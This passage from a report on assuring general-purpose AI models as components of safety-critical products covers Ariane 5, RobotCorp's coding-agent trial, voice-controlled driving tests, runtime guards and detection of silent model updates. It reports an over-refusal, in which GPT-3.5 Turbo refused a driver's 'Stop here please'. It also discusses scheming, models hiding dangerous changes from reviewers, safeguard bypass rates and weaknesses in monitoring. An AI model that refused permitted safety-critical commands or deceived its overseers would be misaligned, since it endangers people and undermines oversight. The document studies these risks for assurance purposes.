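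2. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. A value that depended on this speed became too large for the software to convert to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold at most 32,767.
3. The conversion had no protection against such a value. The software reported an error and the unit's processor shut down, as its specification required after any error.
4. The rocket could not switch to its backup unit, which had identical software and had shut down for the same reason about a twentieth of a second earlier.
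5. The main computer treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data. It swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the air pressure on the turning rocket tore it apart.

The engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, believing that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

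For the variable that failed, this was true on Ariane 4. There is no evidence that anyone checked it against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the companies involved had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. The inquiry also criticised the specification for not stating the unit's own operating limits. It thought such a statement should be mandatory for critical equipment and would have revealed the mismatch.

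### Would a contract have saved it?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Put it in the contract*, call the Ariane 5 crash a "reuse specification error" and think a contract would probably have prevented it. They want every reusable piece of software to state in its code which inputs it can accept. They think any competent review team would then have checked Ariane 5 against that statement.

Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, doubts each step. The engineers thought the dangerous value was improbable, so they might not have written the condition. Even if they had, the supplier's reviewers could not have checked it, because they lacked the trajectory data. Garlington also finds mistakes in Jézéquel and Meyer's sample contract. The contract applies to a number that is already an integer, although the failure happened during the conversion to an integer, and it sets no lower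 limit. Jézéquel replied that their article was much less ambitious than Garlington supposed.

Garlington is persuasive about a condition hidden in the supplier's code, but a contract between the companies would have had a better chance of helping. If the supplier had written "horizontal speed stays within the range for Ariane 4", the company responsible for the whole rocket, which had access to the trajectory, would have had to show that this was true. But the contract would have helped only if somebody had thought to include that condition. It would not have prevented the decision to shut the processor down after an error, because the supplier was following its customer's specification. It also would not have made the backup independent of the unit it was supposed to replace.

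A test could have found the fault even if nobody had written the assumption down. Both the inquiry and Garlington conclude that running the guidance unit with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed it. The project had planned to include the real units in its simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified.

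After the accident, the European Space Agency promised to improve communication between equipment makers and the rocket's designers, according to its *Ariane 501* (1996). The makers would explain how their units behave normally and when they fail, and the designers would explain how they planned to use each unit in flight.

### Assumptions that nobody writes down

The main criticism of safety contracts is that a supplier cannot know everything that will matter in someone else's system, as Ariane 5 illustrates. As Graydon and Bate point out, the fuel level estimator has neither mass nor energy. It can contribute to an accident only through a driver, a gauge and a vehicle that its supplier may never see. They call the contracts for a reusable component "guesses about what might be required". For example, a component might briefly stop the processor from responding to other signals, which would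 be harmless in one product and dangerous in another.

Even a supplier that knows the system well cannot list every assumption its software relies on. Graydon and Bate therefore reject the idea that a product must be safe if all the written assumptions hold. They also note that some evidence does not carry over. For example, an integrator that compiles the same source code for a new processor has to run the functional tests again.

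They still think contracts are useful, as long as the integrator also analyses the hazards of its whole system and looks for unwritten assumptions that the system might violate. This is sensible, but the extra work reduces the saving that made reusable evidence attractive.

Another reply is to search for assumptions more systematically. In *Deriving Safety Contracts to Support Architecture Design of Safety Critical Systems*, Sljivo, Jaradat and colleagues derive contracts from a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers can then compare the contract with the tree to find failures that the assumptions do not cover. The result is only guaranteed to be as complete as the tree. The paper cites Ariane 5 as a case where this kind of analysis does not cover some important assumptions.

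Their more promising idea is to make fewer assumptions. In their example, an aircraft's wheel brakes must respond within 10 milliseconds. The contract for normal braking assumes that the control unit takes no more than 4 milliseconds, the hydraulics no more than 4 and the link between them no more than 0.1. It also assumes a particular processor and compiler, so replacing either could invalidate the contract.

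Sljivo and colleagues add a simple timer. If no braking command has arrived 9 milliseconds after the pilot presses the pedal, the timer activates the emergency brake within 1 more millisecond. The engineers can rely on this without knowing why the command was late, as long as the timer and the emergency brake are independent enough of the normal system. The railway's inspection team could do a similar job for the assistant if it had its own instruments.

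### What the supplier has to provide

All these methods need a specification of what the component should do. An engineer can test the sensor reader against its formula and match the formula to a claim in the larger safety case. If the supplier provides no specification, as with much software of unknown provenance, the customer has to write one for the functions it will use. "Usually gives helpful answers" would not be enough, because nobody could say which answers violated it.

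The component's version must also stay the same, or at least change only with the customer's knowledge. Ariane 5's guidance unit stayed practically the same while the rocket around it changed, so the customer could have discovered the mismatch before launch. If a supplier replaces a component in service, the customer's product can stop meeting the terms on which its engineers accepted the component, even if the customer changes nothing. A safety manual written for the old version would no longer describe the component in use.

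Finally, the supplier has to know how the component can fail, which may be the hardest requirement for a provider of general-purpose AI models to meet. Unless the failure modes are known, the integrator cannot tell which barriers it needs. The brake timer works because its designers knew that a command might arrive late, but it would not react to a wrong command that arrived on time.

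## Can a general-purpose AI model be assured as a component in the same way?

A company that designs a brake controller knows what it will be used for, but the provider of the hosted model probably doesn't know that a railway uses it to read defect reports. The provider studies the model, and the integrator has to study the trains and track crews. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls work on the model itself *upstream* safety and work on its use in a particular setting *downstream* safety.

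### Safety of the model and safety in use

In upstream work, developers look for dangerous abilities that a model would have wherever it is used, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or evading human control. They use standard tests and red teams, experts who try to make the model misbehave. Downstream work starts with a hazard in a particular place and traces its causes. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it needs a limit on how hard it can press against a frail resident. In a factory, the most important control may be a way to disable it before maintenance staff come near.

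Upstream results can be hard to use downstream. McDermid and colleagues mention evaluations in which tens of per cent of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards succeeded, while safety engineers may need unsafe failures to be rarer than one in a million operations. Whether such a model is safe enough depends on its use, which the upstream frameworks mostly leave out. A depot planner has no reason to attack the model's safeguards, so the bypass rate may hardly matter to the railway. The railway has much more need to know how often the model misreads one abbreviation, which providers are unlikely to have measured.

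Aviation regulators deal with this by refusing to judge software alone. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that the US regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane. It also reports that no accident of a modern aircraft came from a failure to check the software against its safety requirements, and that the failures came from requirements that did not cover every hazard, as with the Boeing 737 MAX. Only the company that builds an application on a general-purpose model can analyse the application's hazards, so even a flawless report from the model's provider would leave that company with the part of the work that most often goes wrong.

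The car industry's answer is the safety element out of context, a component that a supplier develops for an assumed use. A member of McDermid's team advised on one such component, a flat electric motor. A car might have one at each wheel, one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or motors only at the back. Analysing every layout was harder than analysing one real car. A language model has far more possible uses than the motor has layouts, because customers can put it into almost anything.

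McDermid and colleagues still want providers to tell integrators about the general ways in which a model departs from what its user intended. They borrow the idea from chemical plants, where engineers ask what would happen if a flow were missing, unwanted, too large or of the wrong substance. In the maintenance assistant, the model might leave out a defect, invent one, exaggerate one or mistake one for another. The integrator can list these errors itself, but it needs the provider to say how often each occurs and what makes it more likely. The team calls its proposal speculative, partly because what a general-purpose model should do is much harder to define than what a valve should do.

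### The RobotCorp trial

Barrett and colleagues tested whether a customer could simply reuse a model developer's safety case. They invented RobotCorp, the robot maker whose register of things not understood was described earlier. Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy worked on the trial for twelve weeks. They played the experts who write the safety argument and the manager who has to rely on it. A research leader and the designer of the method supported them.

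RobotCorp's chief executive at first wanted to use Google's Gemini 2.5 model throughout the company. RobotCorp already had a safety case for code written by people, so the team looked only at new dangers from AI, such as mistakes and scheming. The company required financial losses below $10 million and a very low risk of injury.

Google DeepMind had published a safety case on scheming for this model, and the team hoped to use it as a component safety case. The first obstacle was that it covered only use inside Google, where DeepMind could make assumptions about how well people oversaw the model. RobotCorp would not get that oversight with the model. As the team puts it, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". DeepMind had presented its argument as being about what the model could not do, but it depended partly on controls that stayed at Google.

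The harm thresholds did not match either. DeepMind had ruled out "severe harm" without defining it, and its outside reviewers took this to mean more than $1 billion. RobotCorp's limit was a hundredth of that, so an accident could ruin the customer without contradicting DeepMind's claim. DeepMind and the reviewers had also both identified unresolved defeaters, which RobotCorp could not resolve from outside.

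Barrett had also led the critical review of DeepMind's case, so it is unsurprising that his team found it inadequate. DeepMind had not written it for customers, and one failed attempt does not show that every developer's safety case would fail the same way. But DeepMind itself had restricted the case to internal use, which would have stopped RobotCorp even if the reviewers had found no faults.

### A smaller decision

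The team responded by narrowing RobotCorp's decision from general use of the model to a coding agent for the product development team. It also widened the system under study to include the robots and the way RobotCorp develops software, so that other parts of the system could catch or contain bad code. Most of the evidence for these controls did not exist yet, so the team replaced the decision to deploy with a decision by the head of product development on whether to keep paying for controls and evidence. RobotCorp could reverse that decision without anyone having been hurt.

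This is a sensible way to handle a component that nobody can yet assure, but it did not answer the original question. The team also had not compared the cost of the controls with the time the agent would save, and a manager would need that comparison before paying for them.

The new top-level claim was that the agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm meant a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty. The team allowed 1 in 20,000 for harm involving human malice, 1 in 40,000 for mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for scheming. It left malice and mistakes to other safety cases, which it did not write.

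These figures are placeholders, and nobody derived the 1 in 10,000. The agent could scheme through the robots' code or through RobotCorp's other systems, such as finance, but the claim about the robots' code is assigned the whole allowance for scheming, which leaves none for the other systems. The limit of 1 in 10,000 also covers only three months, so over a year it adds up to about 1 in 2,500, four times the maintenance assistant's target.

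The three-month claim applies to one combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changes, such as when Gemini 2.6 replaces Gemini 2.5, the agent is allowed only to suggest code until RobotCorp has repeated its checks. The claim can therefore still hold after an update, provided that RobotCorp knows about the update. Suspending the agent does not affect code already in customers' robots, so the team counts harm over the products' whole life.

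### What customers want from model developers

Barrett and colleagues think developers should supply safety information with their models, as suppliers in other safety-critical industries provide safety manuals. They ask for three things, illustrated below with invented examples for the maintenance assistant's hosted model.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| The conditions under which the safety claim holds, and the customer's duties | The claim covers ordinary English. The customer must test any abbreviations peculiar to its industry |
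| The ways in which the model can fail or be attacked, with reliability figures | When summarising more than 50 reports at once, the model omits one in about 1 in 2,000 summaries |
| Test results showing how capable an opponent the customer's controls must stop | In 100 attempts, this version hid a dangerous change from an experienced reviewer four times |

The second row would help the integrator most. The integrator could limit each request to 20 reports, or write a few lines of code that count the reports going in and coming out. The third row matters more to RobotCorp, which has to assume that its coding agent might try to deceive reviewers. The team wants the test results tied to an identified configuration, so that customers know when the results no longer apply.

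A developer could save its customers much of this work by showing that its model was unable to cause serious harm even without oversight. Barrett and colleagues expect such arguments to fail for the most capable models. They cite a 2026 incident involving an OpenAI agent and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which the agent showed stealth and awareness of its situation. A developer could instead argue that its model is harmless in every setting because it is aligned with what people want, but the team knows of no such safety case. Customers therefore have to design their own controls and prove that those controls work. The team calls this "a major structural problem" for a technology with millions of users.

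### Spoken commands to a car

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a developer connects a general-purpose model to a control task. They used Talk2Drive, a free program that lets a driver instruct a car by voice. One AI model turns the speech into text, a language model chooses an action, and a short script carries it out.

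The team, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, tried four language models. For each one, a person spoke 30 standard commands into a laptop, ten each for a motorway, a junction and a car park. The researchers recorded the delay and compared the model's chosen action with the action given by Talk2Drive's simple keyword rules.

| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Agreement with keyword rules |
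|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 seconds | 5.2 seconds | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 seconds, for the language model alone | 105 seconds | 19 of 30 |

At 30 metres per second, a typical motorway speed, a car travels about 93 metres during GPT-5.2's average delay and would travel more than three kilometres during Gemini's longest. Feakins and colleagues conclude that models that reason in writing before they answer are entirely unsuitable for cars. That conclusion is too broad to draw from one model and an abandoned attempt with another, especially since developers often let customers shorten the reasoning. The maintenance assistant plans weeks ahead, so it could easily wait 105 seconds.

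The last column does not measure correct answers. For "Please speed up", the keyword rules and all four models chose a move to the left lane. Some disagreements with the rules may have been improvements, but others look dangerous. When the driver asked to slow down and move to the right lane, the speech program gave Claude empty text, and the car's instruction became a move to the left. In another run, the speech program turned an English sentence into Welsh, and GPT-5.2 still chose the same action as the rules. A safety case that covered only the language model would miss the first fault, and a test that scored only the final action would miss the second.

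In the most striking failure, the driver said "Stop here please" and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered that it could not assist with that request. The other three models chose to stop. Nobody knows why GPT-3.5 Turbo refused, though developers do train models to decline some requests for safety reasons. A refusal usually does little harm in a chat window, but refusing to stop a car is a hazard. The model provider and the carmaker could therefore both aim for "safe behaviour" and need opposite responses to the same request.

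Feakins and colleagues set out only to show that a failure can happen, and 30 commands are enough for that but too few to estimate how often it happens. Even if a model obeyed all 30, its true refusal rate could be as high as about one in ten, by the rule of three. The results are also a poor basis for ranking the models, because a person repeated the commands for each one, and the speech program made nearly twice as many errors per word in GPT-5.2's run as in Gemini's. GPT-3.5 Turbo was already very old when tested, and newer models have since replaced the other three. A carmaker would need to repeat the test with its own model, microphone and network, and with many more ways of saying "stop".

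### Safety claims that software can combine

A product with dozens of AI components would need dozens of supplier statements, and somebody would have to combine them again after every change. Xiaofei Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes using software to combine them. In its Composable Assurance Framework, each safety claim is a small record that a computer can read. The record names and describes the property, specifies the measurement, and gives the result and the test conditions. It also links to the evidence, including a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the tested file.

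The framework has three kinds of rule for combining these records. A *propagation* rule works out what happens to a claim when a component changes. Zhao illustrates it with a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. Its 8,000 documents have an accuracy score of 0.95, and the developers add 2,000 documents that score 0.80. The new score is the average weighted by the number of documents:

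(8,000 × 0.95 + 2,000 × 0.80) / 10,000 = 0.92

An *aggregation* rule combines components that work side by side. If two image classifiers vote and their scores for resisting attack are 0.8 and 0.6, Zhao suggests giving the pair the lower score, 0.6. A *dependency* rule makes one claim conditional on another. For example, the chatbot's score for finding the right documents counts only if another record shows that its search model finished training properly. Before each release, software checks all the claims against the company's safety policy and blocks the release if any falls short.

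Checks continue after release. In the example, the chatbot's rate of factual errors rises from 2 to 5 per cent. The policy requires an alert at 3 per cent and a return to the previous version above 4 per cent, so the software sends the alert and restores the previous version. This is much faster than waiting for a committee to review the safety case again.

The calculated scores can still be misleading. The 0.92 describes the documents, but users may not ask about all of them equally. If four-fifths of their questions drew on the new documents, the average accuracy of what the chatbot looked up would be 0.83. Zhao calls the rule for the two classifiers conservative, but if the system needs both to be right and they fail on different images, its score could be as low as 0.4. The software will reliably apply even a bad rule, so an engineer has to choose each rule with the use in mind.

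### When a supplier's claim is missing

Model providers do not currently issue records like these, so an integrator would find many of them missing. The dependency rule handles this well because it accepts the higher claim only if the lower one is present and true. But the rule works only if somebody has declared the dependency. If nobody has recorded that the search tool affects the schedule, the software will not detect that the tool has no safety claim.

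Propagation and aggregation have no general rule for a missing score. Zhao suggests that a record could hold a range instead of a single value, and that conflicting evidence could go to a human reviewer. An integrator could extend the use of ranges by treating a missing score as anything from 0 to 1. If the 2,000 new documents had no score, the combined accuracy would lie between 0.76 and 0.96. For a hosted model with no score at all, the range would be 0 to 1, which is uninformative but accurate. Zhao's sample code reads each score without checking that it exists, so a missing score would probably crash the check. Whether a crash also blocked the release would depend on how the company had set up its systems.

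Hosted models are a further difficulty because the integrator does not have the model file and so cannot fingerprint it. To save time, the framework rechecks only changed components and whatever depends on them, and reuses stored results for the rest. If the provider silently replaces the model, the framework does not register the change, and its records still show the old result as valid. The framework suits a company that holds its own data and models, as in Zhao's example. An integrator would have to add an expiry date to every claim about a hosted component.

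### Trusting the AI part as little as possible

The integrator could avoid needing most of these supplier claims by designing the product so that its safety hardly depends on the model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend this approach in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They argue that tests alone cannot support very strong safety claims, and that nobody understands the internal workings of a large model well enough to supply the missing evidence. They would therefore surround the model with simpler parts, called *guards*, that check its behaviour while it runs and intervene when it breaks a safety rule. Engineers have long treated bought-in software of uncertain origin in much the same way.

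Their clearest example is an AI-flown drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can locate the drone, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. Neither uses AI, so engineers can assure both by established methods. The safety case then needs to include very little about the AI, and updating the AI would not affect the argument.

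The maintenance assistant's fixed rules are already guards of this kind. They work whichever model produced the schedule, because ordinary code can read the dates and line closures directly. A misread report of a cracked rail is harder to catch, because a guard would have to interpret the report, which is the task the integrator gave the model.

Bloomfield and Rushby find the same difficulty in self-driving cars. Conventional software can check whether a planned turn would hit something, but it needs the positions of surrounding objects, which the car usually gets from AI. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software would have had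 the same faulty information.

An emergency brake with its own simple sensor would avoid this, but it would not prevent every kind of accident, and sudden braking is unpleasant and sometimes dangerous. If such a guard acts too often, people will want to switch it off. A second AI model used as the guard might judge better, but both models could fail at the same time. McDermid and colleagues warn that models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations, and that two adapted copies of one model may share its faults.

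Guards are even harder to build for general-purpose AI with no fixed use. When someone asks a model to rewrite a passage, a guard cannot detect whether the person is improving their English or disguising plagiarism. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that general rules built into a model can provide only weak assurance. They acknowledge that training a model to follow written principles seems rather effective, but nobody can predict when it will fail. Developers who try to make the model itself trustworthy might reply that built-in protection is the only kind available in an open-ended chat. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both guarding a model and making it trustworthy have merit.

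Sometimes a change to the product makes a simple guard possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track, so that it no longer has to recognise pedestrians. The railway could ask inspectors to tick a box on the form whenever they find a cracked rail. A few lines of ordinary code could then block any schedule that postponed the repair, even if the model had misread the rest of the report. Inspectors might forget the box, but the railway can train and check them. The railway would still need the model for defects that nobody had thought to put on the form.

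### What developers publish

Some developers publish long documents about their models' risks, but integrators have different questions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, covers catastrophic risks from models that act against their developers' intentions, AI that speeds up AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It states that catastrophic harm caused by certain kinds of misalignment is unlikely from use outside the company, compared with internal use, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". An integrator cannot derive a yearly probability from that, and a single derailment would probably be less severe than the harms the report covers.

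The public version also omits some evidence. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based on Anthropic's internal version. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models had limited abilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

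Examples missing from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer who read only that version could have trusted the monitoring too much. Withholding such examples can be reasonable, because they might help someone evade the monitoring, but an integrator cannot judge how much they would have changed its assessment. The reviewers' main reason for agreeing with Anthropic would also no longer hold once a more capable model arrived.

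The review was relatively lightweight and relied on no evidence beyond the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. METR had more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's July models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

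For the November review, Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing information. Similar terms would suit a component safety case. A provider could show a reviewer how often its model misreads technical text without publishing the examples, and customers would learn whether the reviewer's conclusion relied on evidence they could not see.

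A reviewer also needs a definite claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the discussion of outside auditors is premature, because AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims that could be clearly verified or refuted. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where the science is young and there are no agreed methods of measurement. How often a model misreads defect reports is much easier to measure. A provider and a railway could agree on a set of reports, a model version and a maximum error rate, and a reviewer could check the result within days.

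## How does a safety case stay valid when a supplier changes something?

When a reviewer measures how often the hosted model misreads defect reports, the result applies only to the version tested. The provider might later replace that version, without notice, with one that misreads a depot's abbreviation for a cracked rail. The integrator would then have to learn of the change, identify and suspend the claims that depended on the old version, test the new version, and either restore the assistant or withdraw it.

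An integrator can sometimes delay a model change. If the provider sells dated versions, the integrator can specify one in every request and keep using it until the provider retires it, which gives the integrator a deadline to plan for instead of an unexpected change. But a fixed version covers only the model. The host's software and the safeguards can still change, and the integrator has only the provider's word that the model has not, so it needs its own way to detect changes.

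### Noticing the change

The obvious method is to rerun a fixed set of tests and count the errors. Suppose the old version misreads 1 per cent of test reports, and the integrator wants to notice a rise to 2 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and a 10 per cent chance of missing a real rise. If each test run gives the model one report, the number of runs it needs is roughly

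n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 1.282 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) / (0.02 − 0.01)]² ≈ 1,180

The values 1.645 and 1.282 are the normal distribution's cutoffs for the 5 and 10 per cent. Because errors come in whole numbers, the exact calculation requires slightly more runs, about 1,240, with an alarm at 19 or more errors. In that many runs, an unchanged model would make about 12 errors and the worse one about 25.

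This assumes the integrator knows the old rate. If it has to estimate that rate from an equally large batch, it needs about 2,500 runs on each version. Weekly batches would also set off two or three false alarms a year, and engineers may learn to ignore them. Cutting the false alarms to 1 in 1,000 batches takes about 2,400 runs per batch. Rarer errors take far more runs to detect, about 120,000 for a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

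Detecting that the model has changed is much cheaper than detecting that it has become worse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the problem as a test of whether the model's parameters have changed. A positive result shows the integrator that its test results may be out of date, but not whether the change is harmful. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that the hourly check they ran costs about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. The check works only where the provider returns the probabilities behind each answer.

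*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies models from their answers alone. Parikh asked models for single words ("Name a sound", "Name a poet") and recorded how often each model gave each answer. One answer to each of 40 questions was enough to pick the right model out of 94 in 92.5 per cent of trials. For $7.20 in total, Parikh then checked 96 endpoints that sold open models through the marketplace OpenRouter. Ninety-two matched the model they advertised. One endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick was running Gemma 4, a different company's model, and the other three mismatches were less clear.

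Eighteen of the 92 matching endpoints still differed measurably from other hosts of the same model. Some of these differences came from settings. Of 15 endpoints for one DeepSeek model, 11 had written reasoning switched on for nearly every call and three never used it. So the integrator would do better to compare the hosted model's answers with its own earlier ones than with a catalogue. The integrator should also log what each call costs. Parikh found that a one-line question to Grok 4.7 was billed as 1,247 tokens, against 12 for GPT-4o, which suggests a large block of added text hidden from the customer. If the bill for a fixed question changes, somebody may have changed that text.

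A provider could make substitution harder to detect by sending only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, which *API-TAIL* (2026) calls partial substitution. If the fraction were 1 per cent, the integrator would need about 300 test requests for a 95 per cent chance of reaching the substitute at least once, and one odd answer would not prove substitution. Honest providers also serve the same model in different ways, so a sensitive test can flag a substitution where there was none.

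The integrator can also monitor the product in service. A *safety performance indicator* is a measurement with a preset limit, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. For the assistant, an indicator might be that planners correct no more than three drafts in a hundred. Indicators can reveal problems that no test writer anticipated, but only after the new version is in use. The railway has an advantage over a car here because the assistant plans weeks ahead, so the integrator could hold every draft until the next identity check has passed. At 1,000 schedules a year, a weekly check would hold up about 19 drafts at a time, and an hourly check rarely more than one.

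At 0.86 changes a year, the checks would need to catch more than 99.4 per cent of changes to keep the yearly chance of missing one below 1 in 200, assuming every change matters. Secret swaps at a test depot could show that they are this reliable, but only if the checks caught about 500 swaps in a row.

### Finding the claims and suspending them

Once a change has been detected, someone has to work out which parts of the safety case relied on the old version. In *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat describe a simple way to track this. Each piece of evidence carries a version number and an *input manifest*, a list of everything the engineers used to produce it, with versions. When a part changes, software searches the manifests for older versions of that part and flags the evidence that used them. If the manifests also record how each input was produced,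 the search can follow indirect links, for example from a component's life test to a failure analysis that used it and then to a fault tree. The team applied a related process for modular safety cases to a fuel-level system from the truck maker Scania.

For the assistant, the search might give these results.

| Claim | What its evidence depends on | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed rules block overdue inspections and crews on open lines | The integrator's own code | Stands |
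| The vendor's labels mark urgent defects as urgent | A stored batch of labels | Stands |
| The hosted model misreads defects no more often than in testing | The old version | **Suspended** |
| Planners catch the assistant's mistakes | Their experience of the old version's mistakes | **Suspended** |
| The inspection team catches a missed crack | Inspection software that runs on the same model | **Suspended** |

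Without manifests, an engineer would probably miss the last two rows. However, the method compares version numbers, so it misses silent updates, which leave the number unchanged. The integrator can fix this by assigning its own version numbers and recording a new version whenever an identity check fails. Software still cannot decide whether a flagged claim is false, and Jaradat and colleagues leave that to experts.

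A *revalidation trigger* is an event after which a claim doesn't count as supported until somebody rechecks it. In their review of Google DeepMind's safety case, Barrett and colleagues wanted such triggers defined in advance, including model updates, new uses and new information about threats. They also wanted the case to name the model versions it holds for. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) adds a plan for each reopened claim, specifying whether new evidence will come from proof, simulation or manual review. Engineers then rank the claims by how critical they are and how much the new evidence would cost.

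Suspending a claim in the safety case protects people only if the product's behavior also changes. The Nimrod kept flying while its safety case had hazards marked "Open". The trigger must therefore also stop the assistant from issuing drafts and return planners to their manual procedure, much as RobotCorp's coding agent could only make suggestions after an update.

### Testing the new version

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, has published a template for the argument that comes next. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, call it the continuous-evolution pattern, and its top-level claim is "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U". Three arguments support the claim:

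- The update went through a formal change-control procedure, with a way to return to the old version.
- The new version shows no statistically significant decline on safety tests, compared with the old one.
- Safety performance indicators stay within limits set beforehand.

An audit trail then shows that somebody rechecked and approved the revised case.

The comparison should be stricter, because a small test can easily show "no significant decline" even if the new version is worse. If the integrator tried the new version on only 200 reports, with the same 5 per cent limit on false alarms, it would miss a doubling of the error rate from 1 to 2 per cent about four times in five. An integrator that tested less would therefore pass more updates. Lee and colleagues have a better rule in another of their patterns, for systems with no agreed right answers. It requires the developer to show with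 stated confidence that any increase in risk is smaller than a chosen margin. A small test fails this requirement because it can't exclude a large increase.

The integrator also cannot make the change-control argument, since the provider made the change and may not offer the old version. Lee and colleagues recognise that third-party models can change outside the owner's control. Their case study is an Australian government trial in which GPT-4o replaced one of two people scoring tenders. It uses the pattern for comparing risk when there is no right answer, which leaves the update pattern untested.

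### Restoring or withdrawing the assistant

If the new version passes, the integrator records it as the approved version, restarts the service and restores the suspended claims one at a time. The planners' claim may take longest to restore, because the planners have to learn what the new version gets wrong. If the new version fails on a few abbreviations, the integrator can add code that expands them before the text reaches the model, then test again.

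A fallback supplier is useful at this point only if the integrator has already prepared for the switch. The fallback model needs its own test results, limits and identity checks, which go out of date in the same way, so the integrator would pay to maintain two safety cases while using only one. That may still be worth paying for if a depot can no longer manage weeks of manual planning. If neither model passes and the manual procedure is under strain, the integrator has to withdraw the product and tell the railway it has done so, rather than keep describing the suspension as temporary.

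### Dynamic safety cases

A *dynamic safety case* combines these steps in one system that uses data from operation to update the argument. The idea predates its use for AI. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) credits it to Denney and colleagues, who proposed recalculating confidence in a system's safety throughout its life. In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues called for research on when and how AI developers should update safety cases after release. In December, Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed a management system for frontier AI that would link claims to safety performance indicators and check parts of the argument automatically.

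Later work is mostly about how to calculate confidence. The 2026 method uses indicators to revise confidence in individual claims. It also describes an earlier approach, which starts with a probability for each claim, updates it with counts from operation and passes the results up through the system's safety structure. An unannounced update could corrupt either calculation. If the old version of the assistant drafted 1,000 good schedules, a running count would keep confidence high on Wednesday morning, even though the new version has drafted none. The identity check has to reset the count, or at least give the old results less weight.

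Parts of this are in use. The best example in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of published studies, comes from hospitals. A programme called ACR Assess-AI monitors AI that reads medical images at several facilities, and experts follow up on the findings. *Continuous Safety Assurance for AI-based Driving Functions*, a sales page from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, offers carmakers monitors generated from a safety argument and triggers for redoing the argument after an update. It lists pilots and prototypes but no results. Researchers have also tested change detectors on live commercial models. Nobody seems to have published a case in which a supplier's unannounced update set off an alarm, suspended the right claims and led to a documented decision about a safety-critical product.

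### Who has to tell the integrator?

Most of this work would be unnecessary if the provider told the integrator when the model changed. Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, a provider of general-purpose models must keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. This duty has applied since August 2025, whether or not the integrator's product is high-risk, with exceptions for some open-source models.

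Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models promise to update the documentation for new versions. They also promise to answer an integrator's request for information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. But an integrator has no reason to ask about a change it has not noticed, and neither text requires the provider to give warning before it replaces a model.

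The Act goes further for high-risk systems, where Article 25 requires the maker and its component suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the suppliers will give. A notice clause would fit into that agreement. But the 2026 amendment has delayed most high-risk duties. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028.

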